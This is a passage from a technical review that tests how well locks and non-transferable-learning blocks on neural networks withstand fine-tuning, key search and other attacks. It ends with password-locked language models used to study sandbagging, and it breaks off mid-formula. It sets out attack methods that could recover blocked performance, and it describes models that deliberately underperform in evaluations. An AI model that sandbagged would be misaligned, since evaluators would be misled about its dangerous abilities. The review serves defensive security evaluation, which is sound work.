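| Dataset | Normal network | CUTI-domain | H-NTL | NTL | CUPI-domain | SOPHON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
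| Digits | 97.7 / 56.0 | 97.0 / 9.5 | 97.5 / 9.6 | 95.6 / 12.2 | 96.7 / 8.8 | 95.2 / 9.9 |
| Rotated MNIST (digits at different angles) | 99.2 / 62.4 | 99.2 / 15.5 | 99.0 / 10.8 | 98.7 / 12.3 | 98.8 / 21.0 | 96.6 / 38.8 |
| CIFAR-10 and STL-10 | 88.2 / 65.7 | 85.1 / 10.7 | 87.2 / 9.9 | 83.9 / 9.9 | 86.0 / 11.3 | 69.5 / 24.8 |
| VisDA | 86.8 / 37.7 | 85.3 / 8.9 | 86.5 / 8.6 | 82.0 / 10.9 | 84.6 / 8.2 | 77.3 / 10.9 |
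| Office-Home | 66.4 / 36.9 | 56.7 / 17.8 | 51.1 / 17.0 | 64.8 / 32.4 | 11.6 / 2.3 | 45.9 / 17.6 |
| DomainNet | 45.6 / 9.9 | 14.0 / 2.0 | 33.3 / 2.1 | 7.6 / 1.4 | 0.8 / 0.3 | 30.1 / 2.5 |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 79.9 / 56.9 | 78.3 / 26.7 | 79.2 / 42.7 | 78.0 / 27.1 | 77.5 / 29.5 | 79.4 / 29.5 |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 89.5 / 47.3 | 88.4 / 18.3 | 89.1 / 22.1 | 85.8 / 18.0 | 87.8 / 11.5 | 86.7 / 21.6 |
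| TerraInc (wildlife cameras at different sites) | 93.6 / 14.9 | 87.9 / 0.8 | 88.4 / 14.6 | 90.0 / 8.8 | 82.4 / 1.3 | 88.8 / 7.1 |
| Average | 83.0 / 43.0 | 76.9 / 12.2 | 79.0 / 15.3 | 76.3 / 14.8 | 69.6 / 10.4 | 74.4 / 18.1 |

The methods mostly work as intended on datasets with few classes, but they work much less well on Office-Home, which has 65 classes, and DomainNet, which has 345. On Office-Home, NTL kept nearly all of the permitted accuracy but lowered accuracy on the blocked domain by only 4.5 points. The other four methods blocked better but lost between 9.7 and 54.7 points on the permitted domain. On DomainNet, every method lost at least 12 points of permitted accuracy, and CUPI-domain's fell to 0.8%, close to the 0.3% expected from guessing.

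By the benchmark's combined score, which rewards high accuracy on permitted data and low accuracy on blocked data, an owner with DomainNet pictures would do better not to block anything. The normal network, which has no block, scores 68, while H-NTL scores 66, SOPHON 64, CUTI-domain 56, NTL 53 and CUPI-domain 50.

Hong and colleagues' choice of settings may explain part of this. For each method, they tried five values around the designers' original setting and kept the one with the best combined score on held-out validation pictures. If one of the five had nearly switched off the blocking term, the model would have scored close to 68, and they would have picked it. The range was therefore probably too narrow for DomainNet, and these figures may understate how well the methods can perform there.

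CIFAR-10 with STL-10 is a reasonable choice for testing attacks. Four of the five blocks are clean there, and the normal network's blocked accuracy leaves about 55 points to recover. An attack on the NTL model for Office-Home could recover only 4.5 points, so a failure would prove nothing. But the attacks are then tested on one of the easier cases for the defence, with ten classes and a large visible difference between the domains.

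### Fine-tuning on permitted pictures

On permitted pictures, direct-all (fine-tuning the whole network) and initFC-all (the same after resetting the last layer) are the FTAL and RTAL of the early watermark tests. The two FC versions train only the last layer. With 10% of the permitted data, the models reached these accuracies on the permitted and then the blocked domain:

| Blocked model | No attack | initFC-FC | direct-FC | direct-all | initFC-all | TransNTL |
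|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 83.9 / 9.9 | 84.2 / 10.0 | 84.0 / 9.9 | 84.7 / 9.8 | 84.0 / 9.8 | 81.7 / 44.3 |
| CUTI-domain | 85.1 / 10.6 | 85.4 / 10.6 | 85.2 / 10.6 | 85.3 / 10.9 | 84.2 / 10.6 | 81.3 / 61.0 |
| H-NTL | 87.2 / 9.9 | 87.2 / 10.2 | 87.3 / 9.9 | 88.0 / 10.1 | 87.8 / 16.2 | 86.3 / 63.7 |
| SOPHON | 69.5 / 24.8 | 71.9 / 23.3 | 74.3 / 23.8 | 83.4 / 32.2 | 82.2 / 38.1 | 83.8 / 60.1 |
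| CUPI-domain | 86.0 / 11.3 | 85.9 / 11.3 | 86.1 / 11.3 | 85.5 / 11.3 | 85.3 / 11.4 | 83.1 / 60.6 |

Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy on the blocked domain by more than 10 points in only one of its 20 runs, which was against SOPHON. SOPHON's block had removed much of the model's accuracy on the permitted domain, and retraining the whole network restored most of the loss. Accuracy on the blocked domain also rose, by 7.4 points with the original last layer and 13.3 with a new one. A paying customer who only wanted better accuracy on permitted images could therefore have weakened the block unintentionally.

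TransNTL raised all five models to between 44.3% and 63.7%, recovering 62% to 96% of the accuracy that the blocks had removed. Accuracy on the permitted domain fell by at most 3.8 points, and SOPHON's rose by 14.3. H-NTL resisted plain fine-tuning well but lost the most to TransNTL. H-NTL trains the network to answer blocked pictures by their style alone, and TransNTL trains it to give the same answer when noise or blur changes a picture's style. The attack may therefore undo what H-NTL relies on, although Hong and colleagues don't test this.

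### The worst case for each method

The next table lists the highest blocked accuracy from each of the three groups of attacks, with the attack that achieved it. The recovered fraction uses the highest of the three accuracies, measured against the normal network's 65.7%.

| Method | Before | Permitted data (all TransNTL) | Labelled blocked data | Unlabelled blocked data | Recovered, worst case | Permitted accuracy, before and after worst case |
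|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9 | 44.3 | 37.8 (initFC-all) | 52.8 (PLUE) | 77% | 83.9, 71.5 |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7 | 61.0 | 15.9 (initFC-all) | 63.8 (PLUE) | 97% | 85.1, 76.1 |
| H-NTL | 9.9 | 63.7 | 53.3 (direct-all) | 42.1 (DIFO) | 96% | 87.2, 86.3 |
| SOPHON | 24.8 | 60.1 | 72.9 (direct-all) | 56.7 (SHOT) | 118% | 69.5, 68.0 |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3 | 60.6 | 58.4 (direct-all) | 43.6 (PLUE) | 91% | 86.0, 83.1 |

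SOPHON's 118% includes some new learning, because the attacker trained on labelled blocked pictures that the normal network never saw. The fair ceiling would be the accuracy of a normal network given the same extra training, which Hong and colleagues don't report. If that network reached 80%, for example, the recovered fraction would be 48.1 divided by 55.2, or 87%. Without labelled blocked pictures, the best attack on SOPHON was TransNTL, which reached 60.1%, a recovered fraction of 86%.

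An attacker doesn't need all 15 attacks to restore most of this performance. Either TransNTL or PLUE produced the worst case for every method except SOPHON, and they were the only attacks that gained more than 10 points on all five models. Someone with a few hundred labelled permitted pictures and some unlabelled blocked ones could run both.

After the strongest attack on each method, NTL still keeps blocked accuracy 12.9 points below the normal 65.7%, CUPI-domain 5.1, H-NTL 2.0 and CUTI-domain 1.9. The methods also lowered permitted accuracy, by 4.4 points for NTL, 2.3 for CUPI-domain, 1.0 for H-NTL and 3.2 for CUTI-domain. CUTI-domain therefore lowered the owner's accuracy by more than it lowered the best attacker's, although it had the best average combined score across the nine datasets before any attack.

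### Counting failures and counting on one success

The same 75 results can also be read much more favorably to the methods. Blocked accuracy rose by more than 10 points in only 25 of them. By that standard, NTL, CUTI-domain and CUPI-domain each withstood 11 of the 15 attacks, H-NTL withstood 10 and SOPHON 7. Four methods also look fairly solid on average blocked accuracy across all 15 attacks, which was 19.5% for NTL, 21.0% for CUTI-domain, 22.1% for H-NTL and 22.7% for CUPI-domain, compared with 41.6% for SOPHON.

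An average like this assumes that the attacker picks one attack at random and then gives up. Suppose instead that the attacker picks several different attacks at random from the 15. Against a method that withstands 11 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{11}{n}}{\binom{15}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of attacks tried. That is 27% for one attack, 64% for three and 85% for five. With 12 attacks, success is certain. A real attacker would do better than this, since papers and code already show which attacks to try first.

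An attacker can keep trying, because each attempt starts from a copy of the weights, a failed one uses only computing time, and the owner never finds out. Hong and colleagues ran all their experiments on an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. About 100 hand-labelled blocked pictures are enough to tell which attempt worked. So for an owner who releases the weights and fears a determined thief, the highest number in each row is what matters.

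The average is still useful to an owner who only wants to stop ordinary customers from using the model on the wrong data, perhaps because a licence forbids it, and who doesn't expect them to look up attacks. The relevant evidence for that owner is the plain fine-tuning on permitted pictures, which the blocks survived in 19 of 20 runs. Wang and colleagues promised more in the NTL paper, where they presented the method as protection against people who steal models.

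### How much weight the numbers can carry

Hong and colleagues give one number for each combination, with no error bars and no count of repeated runs. CUPI-domain's permitted accuracy before any attack is 86.0% in three of their tables and 85.5% in a fourth, so something varied slightly between them. Other results suggest that the variation can be much larger. In their 2024 paper, they attacked other NTL models for the same two datasets with TransNTL and the same 10% of the data, and reached 49.7% in one direction and 60.3% in the other. The average is 55.0%, compared with 44.3% in the benchmark. Because 55.0% is also higher than NTL's worst case of 52.8%, NTL's apparent lead over the other methods may be partly due to chance.

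*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) tests how well locked language models resist fine-tuning, and repeats its runs with three random seeds. In the fine-tuning runs on computer code, the unprotected baseline's results varied more between seeds than the models' results differed from each other, so a single run could have put the models in almost any order.

Noise of this size would change the ranking of the five methods but not the main result. Taking the highest of 15 noisy numbers slightly overstates the true maximum, but even a ten-point error can't explain a rise from 10% to 60% on five separately trained models.

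Hong and colleagues tuned each block for its score before any attack. An owner who expected attacks would tune it for its score afterwards, which might favour different values. The paper describes no search over the attacks' settings, and several attacks destroyed the model instead of restoring it. Better tuning of the attacks would probably have turned some of the 50 failures into successes. The benchmark also leaves out JailNTL, copying by distillation, and any combination of attacks. For an owner using these five models as they stand, the worst cases are therefore a minimum for how much performance an attacker could restore.

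The network is small and old by current standards, and it was given pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels. In the one direct comparison with a bigger network, the defence did much worse. With labelled blocked pictures, direct-all brought Deng and colleagues' NTL model, built on the larger CAFormer network, to 84.4%, against 17.6% in NTLBench, though they also had far more data. An attack's failure in the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it would fail on other networks, though a success does show that the attack can work.

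### Who made the benchmark

Ziming Hong, Yongli Xiang and Tongliang Liu created the benchmark. Hong and Liu also designed TransNTL and were among the designers of H-NTL, and all three worked on JailNTL. The same group therefore produced the main attack on these methods, one of the methods, and the test that compares them. They benefit if blocks look fragile and TransNTL looks strong, and they know best how to run TransNTL.

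Their results don't look slanted in their own favour. Their H-NTL failed almost completely against their own attack, and PLUE, which other researchers designed for ordinary adaptation, beat TransNTL on two of the five models. Familiarity with their own methods might still have helped H-NTL keep its high permitted accuracy, or given TransNTL an advantage over attacks that they ran with standard settings. This makes comparisons between attacks less reliable than the worst cases, because a badly run attack can only understate the worst case.

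There is little evidence from outside the group. Deng and colleagues confirmed that the original NTL fails against fine-tuning on labelled blocked data, and found in their tests that SOPHON fails against some optimisers. No independent group seems to have published tests of CUTI-domain, H-NTL or CUPI-domain with these attacks.

### Methods that have appeared since

New blocking methods keep appearing, but none seems to have published results against all 15 attacks. *Adaptive Bayesian Early-Exit Networks for Efficient Non-Transferable Learning* (Luan, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds classifiers at several depths of a network, so that some pictures can be classified before the last layer. It trains only these classifiers and leaves the rest of the network, the backbone, unchanged. Permitted and blocked pictures use different sets of weights, so keeping accuracy high on permitted pictures no longer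 competes with keeping it low on blocked ones.

Luan and colleagues list three advantages of their method, which are less computation in training, less computation in use, and a wider gap between permitted and blocked accuracy. None of these concerns an attacker who holds the weights, and the design may be vulnerable to one. If the backbone never learns to fail on blocked pictures, its features for them should still be good, and an attacker could discard the exits and train a single new layer on top. Training only the last layer recovered nothing from the five models in NTLBench, but in those models the blocking had also affected the features. The quickest test of the new method would be initFC-FC with a few hundred labelled blocked pictures.

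*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a way to make language models hard to fine-tune. The owner finds a small subset of the weights early in training, trains only that subset from then on, and releases all the weights without revealing which ones belong to it. Anyone else who fine-tunes the model has to update every weight, which the researchers report makes training unstable and reduces the gains. The owner can still fine-tune the model using the list of trained weights, so the list works like a key. An attacker would probably try to work out the list, and the weights outside it might look different because they stopped changing early.

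*DETER* (2026) measures resistance better than a single accuracy figure does. It suppresses a language model's knowledge of medicine during the last 40% of its initial training, then counts how much medical text an attacker needs before the model matches a normally trained one. It divides that amount by what the attacker would need for a model whose training data never included the medical text. A ratio above 1 means that the protected model is a worse starting point than one that never learned the subject. NTLBench lacks this comparison, so it doesn't show how well an attacker could do with the same 10% of the data but without the protected model. Stronger suppression increased the amount of text an attacker needed only up to a point, after which it mostly damaged the model's general ability. Larger models offered a better trade-off, so results from VGG-13 may not hold at other sizes.

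Protections for image and video generators have a similar gap in testing. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey of these protections, finds that many have not been tested under continued fine-tuning or a change of domain, and recommends that benchmarks include attempts to bypass a protection by fine-tuning. Results on classifiers, whether good or bad, may not carry over to generators. *Patronus* (2025), which defends text-to-image models, argues that existing defences against fine-tuning suit simple classification and can't easily handle generators, which have several components and much broader prior knowledge.

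## Do models locked with a secret key withstand fine-tuning?

For a locked model, the blocked domain is every input without the key. Any ordinary labelled picture is therefore a labelled blocked example, which makes a locked model easier for a thief to attack than an NTL model. The thief can fine-tune on such pictures, try to find the key, or make a new key that works. The supervised reference is the locked model's accuracy with the right key.

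How hard the job is depends on what the key changes, because that determines what a thief without the key still holds.

| What the key changes | Examples | What the thief holds |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | HPNN, Deep-Lock | Weights that work only with the key (HPNN) or encrypted ones (Deep-Lock) |
| Some of the weights | NNSplitter, AdaLoc | All the other weights, unaltered |
| The input | Secret-key pixel transformations | A complete network trained on scrambled pictures |
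| Signals inside the network | Shuffled feature maps, passports, SpanKey | A complete network that expects a particular disturbance partway through |
| The fit to particular hardware | Soft and hard hardware locks | A working model that runs slowly elsewhere (soft) or encrypted weights (hard) |

### Locks on the weights

HPNN (Hardware Protected Neural Network), which Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava published in 2020, makes training depend on a secret key stored in a trusted chip. The trained model gives correct answers only on a chip with the key, but a thief can still read its weights and retrain them. *Deep-Lock* (Alam and Mukhopadhyay, 2020) cites the HPNN paper's own test, in which an attacker fine-tuned locked models with 10% of the training data. Accuracy reached 82.43% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with 6,000 labelled pictures, and 78.53% on CIFAR-10 with 5,000.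 *Deep-Lock* doesn't report the accuracy of a model trained from scratch on the same data, so it is unclear how much the stolen weights contributed.

Deep-Lock encrypts the weights after training. A key schedule, which is a procedure for deriving many keys from one master key, gives each weight $w$ its own key $k$. The owner then stores

$$w' = \text{Sbox}[\,w \oplus k\,]$$

Here $\oplus$ flips the bits of $w$ wherever $k$ has a 1, and the S-box is a fixed table that replaces each value with another. A user with the master key reverses both steps for every query.

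Alam and Mukhopadhyay used Deep-Lock to lock three small networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and gave the attacker 10% of the training data. Fine-tuning never raised accuracy above chance, and they concluded that the lock resists it. But an attacker could do much better by discarding the encrypted weights and training a new network from scratch. Yan (2026), in *SpanKey*, trained a small network this way on 5,000 MNIST digits and reached 96.9% accuracy. Fine-tuning the Deep-Lock networks probably failed for numerical reasons. If the weights are 32-bit numbers, scrambling their bits gives values anywhere from almost zero to about $10^{38}$, and a network that starts with such values can't train.

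The result therefore shows that the encrypted weights are useless as a starting point, which is the most any lock can achieve against fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the encryption is strong. Alam and Mukhopadhyay used the S-box from AES, a standard cipher, and that table is public. A thief can invert it to get $w \oplus k$, so the encryption's security depends on the keys being unpredictable. They also used the AES key schedule, which was not designed to supply separate keys for a million weights. In its 128-bit version, anyone who learns one 16-byte round key can compute all the others. Alam and Mukhopadhyay report no attack of this kind. The lock also doesn't stop a customer who has received the master key from decrypting the weights and saving them.

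### Locks on the input

In *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) scrambled the input images rather than modifying the network. They cut each image into small blocks and rearranged the values inside every block in the same secret order. A 2-by-2 block in three colours has 12 values, which can be ordered in about 479 million ways. A network trained on the scrambled images should work only for someone who can scramble new images in the same way.

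On CIFAR-10 with 2-by-2 blocks, the locked ResNet-18 scored 94.7% with the right key, 25.8% with a wrong one and 34.4% on unscrambled pictures, so it kept some accuracy without the right key even before any attack. The attack fine-tuned the network for 30 epochs on 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled pictures scrambled with a made-up key. The best result was 46.5%.

The same pair published two more papers the next year. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (MaungMaung and Kiya, 2021) added two more ways of altering the values in a block, inverting about half of them or encrypting about half, and gave the attacker up to 10,000 pictures. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2021) moved the shuffling inside the network, to the grids of signals that pass between layers, and retested the original lock for comparison. The table gives accuracy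 on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning.

| Lock | Right key | 100 pictures | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pixels, 2-by-2 blocks (2020 test) | 94.7 | 18.6 | 34.4 | 46.5 | not reported |
| The same lock, retested in 2021 | 94.8 | 33.9 | 70.7 | 78.0 | not reported |
| Shuffled pixels, 4-by-4 blocks | 92.6 | 12.7 | 38.3 | 46.7 | 86.3 |
| Inverted pixels, 4-by-4 blocks | 93.4 | 10.6 | 37.3 | 47.4 | 87.1 |
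| Features shuffled after the first layer | 94.8 | 18.5 | 55.4 | 69.4 | not reported |
| Features shuffled after the last group of layers | 95.2 | 87.4 | 73.3 | 94.6 | not reported |

In the retest, the result for the same lock rose from 46.5% to 78.0% with the same number of pictures and epochs. The made-up key may explain the difference. In the 2020 test, the attacker used it to scramble the pictures before training, which makes the task harder. A thief who only wants a working model can train it on plain pictures instead. The description of the 2021 attack mentions no such key. AprilPyone and Kiya don't comment on the gap, and the two tests may have differed in other ways.

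MaungMaung and Kiya describe their locks as robust because fine-tuning on 10,000 images did not raise accuracy to the level reached with the correct key, but an attack can succeed without matching that level. Fine-tuning brought all six locked models to between 83% and 87% accuracy, compared with 90.5% to 93.4% with the key. Whether the locks were broken depends on how accurate a new network trained from scratch on the same images would be, which they do not report.

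### Searching for the key

Fine-tuning isn't the only option. MaungMaung and Kiya also tried to recover the key itself, in a search that assumes the attacker knows the type of transformation and the block size:

1. Start with a random key and measure the model's accuracy on some labelled pictures.
2. Swap two entries of the key and measure again.
3. Keep the swap if accuracy rose, and otherwise undo it.
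4. Repeat for every pair of entries.

A 4-by-4 block has 48 values and so 1,128 pairs, which take very little computing to search. On CIFAR-10 the search reached 25.7% against shuffled pixels, 37.4% against inverted ones and 81.0% against encrypted ones. The encryption lock was the weakest because encrypted values carry almost no information, so the network relies on the values that the lock leaves alone, and the attacker only has to locate those.

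The figure for inverted pixels probably understates the danger. That key is a list of 48 ones and zeros that marks which values to invert. The search swaps pairs of entries, which never changes the number of ones, so it can't reach the true key unless the random starting key has the right number. Only about 8% of random keys do. An attacker could avoid this limit by flipping one entry at a time. Accuracy could guide that search, at least near the true key, because MaungMaung and Kiya found that a single wrong entry lowers accuracy by 9.7 points on average.

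Larger blocks allow more keys but can weaken the lock. With 16-by-16 blocks, the inverted-pixel network was barely locked, scoring 92.7% with the right key, 88.3% with a wrong one and 89.0% on plain pictures.

### Shuffled features and forged passports

Shuffling channels inside the network allows far more possible keys, because those layers have 64 to 512 channels instead of three colours. AprilPyone and Kiya found that this made the key harder to recover only when the shuffle came early in the network. Their key search reached 16.4% to 23.6% at the three earliest positions, less than against any of the pixel locks. It reached 50.1% and 89.3% at the two latest positions, although those locks have the most possible keys.

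The last position is the weakest because ResNet-18 only averages each channel and applies its final layer after it. Averaging ignores the order of the values within a channel, so many keys are equivalent. The attacker can also save the signals once and recompute only the last step for each swap. Fine-tuning is also easier because it only has to correct the simple calculation that follows the shuffle. It restored 87.4% with 100 labelled pictures but only 73.3% with 500, which suggests that single runs vary a lot.

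Passport-based networks, which Fan, Ng and Chan introduced in 2019, use a more elaborate key. The passport is a set of signals that the owner extracts from secret pictures with a trained network, and the model's passport layers need it to compute correct answers. An attacker can freeze the weights and train a replacement passport on labelled pictures until the network works. A working forgery would also bring back the ownership disputes that Fan and colleagues designed passports to prevent, in which two people each show a plausible watermark for the same model.

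In a comparison with their own lock, MaungMaung and Kiya list a passport network that reaches 94.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with its real passport and 70.0% with a reverse-engineered one. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 75.5% and 35.0%. Their 2020 paper reports 10% for the same scheme with a wrong passport, so the reverse-engineered passport recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10. They don't say how much data the reverse-engineering took or whether they ran the attack themselves, so the result is hard to compare with the fine-tuning results.

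### SpanKey and 50 labelled digits

SpanKey, which Yan published in May 2026, alters the signals inside the network with a key that changes at every query. The owner keeps a secret matrix $B$ with a few rows. For each query, the software draws random numbers $\alpha$, mixes the rows into a key, and uses it to rescale the signals $h$ at chosen layers:

$$k = \alpha^{\top} B, \qquad h' = h \odot (1 + \gamma \tanh(k))$$

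With $\gamma = 0.5$, each signal changes by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Every mixture of the rows of $B$ is a valid key. A random key is almost certain to be invalid. For example, if $B$ has 8 rows and the layer has 1,000 signals, on average 99.2% of a random key's squared length lies outside the set of valid keys.

Training with valid keys alone doesn't produce a lock. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way scored 90.4% with a valid key and 90.1% with an invalid one, because it had learned to ignore the disturbance from the key. Yan calls this key absorption. The version that worked best adds an eleventh output, "reject", and trains the network to predict it whenever the key is invalid. Accuracy was then 90.3% with a valid key and 0% with an invalid one.

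Yan attacked a small network for MNIST that uses this method, assuming that the thief has the weights but not $B$. The first attack runs the model without a key. The network rejected 99.2% of the digits and classified 0.9% correctly, compared with 99.0% when given a valid key. In a separate test, a model of the same kind rejected 81.7% and classified 18.3% correctly, so the behaviour without a key varies.

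For the second attack, Yan deleted the "reject" output and fine-tuned the rest for 10 epochs on a few labelled digits.

| Labelled digits | Fine-tuned, last layer only | Fine-tuned, whole network | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 64.8 |
| 100 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 72.3 |
| 500 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 88.9 |
| 1,000 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 93.4 |
| 5,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 96.9 |

Fine-tuning the locked model on 50 digit images, about five per class, recovered 99% of the lost accuracy. A new network trained from scratch on the same images reached only 64.8% accuracy, which makes this unusually strong evidence that the lock was broken. Retraining only the last layer was enough, so the lock had left the internal features intact.

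Yan argues that the "reject" output works because training can raise it without changing the order of the other ten outputs. If that is right, a thief could ignore the "reject" output and take the highest of the other ten, without needing even 50 labels. Yan doesn't report accuracy after deleting the "reject" output and before fine-tuning, which would test this directly.

The third attack cuts the network off after its first layer and pooling step to avoid the lock, then trains a new classifier on the 3,136 outputs. This did worse than training from scratch at every sample size, for example 58.8% against 64.8% with 50 digits and 96.2% against 96.9% with 5,000. Yan concludes that the key contaminated the early features. But the first layer of an unlocked network might do no better, and the experiment didn't test one.

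An attacker who obtains $B$ needs no training. A single random mixture of its rows gave 99.2% accuracy, and 300 attempts to find a better one raised this by only 0.1 points. Yan accepts that the lock fails once the weights leak to someone with a little labelled data, and recommends the lock for online services that keep their weights private. Yan tested the attacks only on MNIST, the easiest dataset in the paper. SpanKey versions of two language models, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, rejected every input with an invalid key, but Yan didn't try to remove the lock from them by fine-tuning.

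### Locks that depend on the hardware

Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, use the properties of a chip as the key. Their soft locks exploit the fact that only some chips speed up sparse networks, in which many weights are zero, or handle particular low-precision number formats. The owner fine-tunes the model to work at one sparsity level $p_1$ and fail at another, $p_2$:

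$$L = L(f_{p_1}(x), y) + \lambda\,\big(\epsilon - L(f_{p_2}(x), y)\big)^2$$

With $\epsilon = 5$, the second term is smallest when the loss at $p_2$ is 5, meaning the model gives the correct class a probability of about 0.7%. A ResNet-18 locked in this way kept 76% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which fell to 1% when Clifford and colleagues set half of the model's weights to zero.

They then retrained the locked models at the forbidden sparsity. Those locked at 50% sparsity regained most of their accuracy in about five epochs, but those locked at 5% or 25% never matched the accuracy of an unlocked model at the same sparsity. For BERT, a language model tested on text classification, recovery took about as long as fine-tuning an ordinary sparse BERT, so the stolen copy saved the attacker little or no time.

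Clifford and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the weights. They reasoned that the locked state might occupy only a small region of possible weights, so a random change could move the model out of it. The noise restored a significant share of the accuracy in some of their setups and almost none in others. This method needs no training data and much less compute than retraining.

A soft lock also leaves the permitted version of the model fully usable to an attacker without the right chip, who can emulate the chip in software at a lower speed. For OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, emulating a sparse network cut the speed from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens (word fragments) per second, and emulating a low-precision format cut it from 3,505 to 1,865. This roughly doubles the cost of running the model, which might deter a company that serves millions of users but not someone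 who wants the model for private use.

Hard locks encrypt or shuffle the weights with a key derived from a fingerprint of the chip. One such fingerprint counts the clock cycles a graphics card takes to perform a long series of additions. This fingerprint has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, and different card models can share one, as the RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000 do (4b85a). Clifford and colleagues print the values for several common cards, so a thief who knows a model is locked to one of them can look up the key.

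Clifford and colleagues process the weights before encryption so that a wrong key yields plausible-looking numbers. This slows down guessing because the attacker has to test the accuracy of every candidate model. A stronger fingerprint uses the random state of a chip's memory when it powers on, which differs between individual chips. A thief with no access to the chip gets about as little from a model locked this way as from one locked with Deep-Lock, and has no usable weights to fine-tune. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that none of their locks is secure alone against a determined attacker with enough access.

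### What happens when the owner updates the model

Owners often fine-tune a model after release, which can accidentally undo the lock. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested three locks that alter or remove a few important weights and keep the original values as the key. AdvParams adds small, carefully chosen errors to the weights, NNSplitter uses reinforcement learning to pick a secret block of weights, and CoreLocker disables influential channels.

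The paper that introduced the AdaLoc lock locked a large ResNet-152 trained on MNIST, fine-tuned the locked model on a new dataset, and measured its accuracy without the key. The table gives accuracy with the key, then without it.

| Lock | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 93.1 / 87.2 | 94.3 / 91.8 | 87.4 / 87.0 |
| NNSplitter | 93.1 / 90.3 | 94.3 / 93.4 | 87.4 / 86.2 |
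| CoreLocker | 93.1 / 81.7 | 94.3 / 80.1 | 87.4 / 76.3 |
| AdaLoc | 92.6 / 10.0 | 91.3 / 10.0 | 88.9 / 1.0 |

The 93.4% accuracy for NNSplitter is the highest for an older lock. It is more useful as a warning to owners than as a measure of what a thief with a small sample could do, because the fine-tuning taught the model a new task. The networks also started from public ImageNet weights, so someone with the same labelled CIFAR-10 images could probably have reached a similar accuracy without the stolen model.

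AdaLoc uses the 5% of neurons with the largest weights as its key and sets them to zero in the released model. Later updates change only those neurons, and the owner never releases the updated values, so the public part of the model stays exactly as it was. The result in the last row of the table is therefore almost guaranteed by the design. In the other rows, fine-tuning adjusted the locked weights themselves, while in AdaLoc's row nobody tried to repair the damage.

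In a separate test, Wang, Ma and colleagues gave an attacker up to 20% of the data for fine-tuning. The attacker's best accuracy was 6.1% on CIFAR-100, 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST. These results are suspiciously low, because 20% of CIFAR-10 is 10,000 pictures, and with that many, MaungMaung and Kiya's attacks reached 83% to 87% on a much smaller network, even with a made-up key. The attack's settings may have been poor. If a locked ResNet-152 really can't learn from 10,000 pictures, a thief would do better to start from the public ImageNet version.

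Wang, Ma and colleagues point out that anyone can see from the zeros which neurons are missing. This suggests a better attack, in which a thief could fill the gaps with the corresponding neurons from the public ImageNet model and then fine-tune the whole network. Their analysis excludes attackers who exploit the way AdaLoc selects its key. They also don't test copying by distillation, relying instead on the earlier analysis of CoreLocker.

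Their proof that removing the key ruins the model shows only that an upper limit on the variance of the outputs shrinks by a factor of at least $(1-\alpha)^L$, where $\alpha$ is the share of weights removed and $L$ is the number of layers. With 5% of the weights removed and 152 layers, the factor is about 0.0004. But a network whose logits all shrink to a fiftieth of their size still gives the same top answer. The experiments show that accuracy does collapse when the key is missing, but the theorem doesn't establish whether fine-tuning can restore it.

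### Who ran the attacks

Most of these results come from the designers of the locks being tested. These results include the fine-tuning figures for HPNN, which Alam and Mukhopadhyay took from its designers, and the tests of Deep-Lock, the secret-key classifiers, SpanKey, the hardware locks and AdaLoc. Designers have little reason to search hard for a successful attack, so their failures to break a lock deserve less weight than their successes. Yan's 97.9% result is convincing partly because it counts against Yan's own method.

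Wang, Ma and colleagues tested AdvParams and NNSplitter as outsiders, but they had an interest in making these older locks look weak because they were promoting a competing one. The test of CoreLocker was hardly independent, since six of the lock's seven designers also worked on AdaLoc. Similarly, MaungMaung and Kiya list the 70.0% figure for passports to show that their own lock is better. Even the higher figure for shuffled pixels comes from the paper that proposed a replacement.

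An independent test would take few resources. Yan published code, as did Clifford and colleagues, and most of the networks are small enough to retrain on one graphics card. AdaLoc would be a good place to start, because filling in its missing neurons requires only downloaded public weights and some labelled pictures.

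## Do locked language models give way too?

A language model can be locked so that a password in the prompt unlocks it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to find out whether evaluators can uncover an ability that a model hides. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the prompts failed to bring it out. A model that deliberately underperforms in a test is sandbagging. To measure how well an evaluator's methods work, researchers need models with a hidden ability of known size.

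An evaluator and a thief both try to restore the ability without the password, so a method that reassures evaluators also weakens the protection of an owner who relies on the lock.

### How to put a password on an ability

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a model on two sets of examples at once:

$$D_{lock} = \{(x,\,y) : y\sim\pi^{weak}(x)\}\;\cup\;\{(\text{pwd}+x+\text{pwd},\;y) : y\sim\pi^{strong}(x)\}$$

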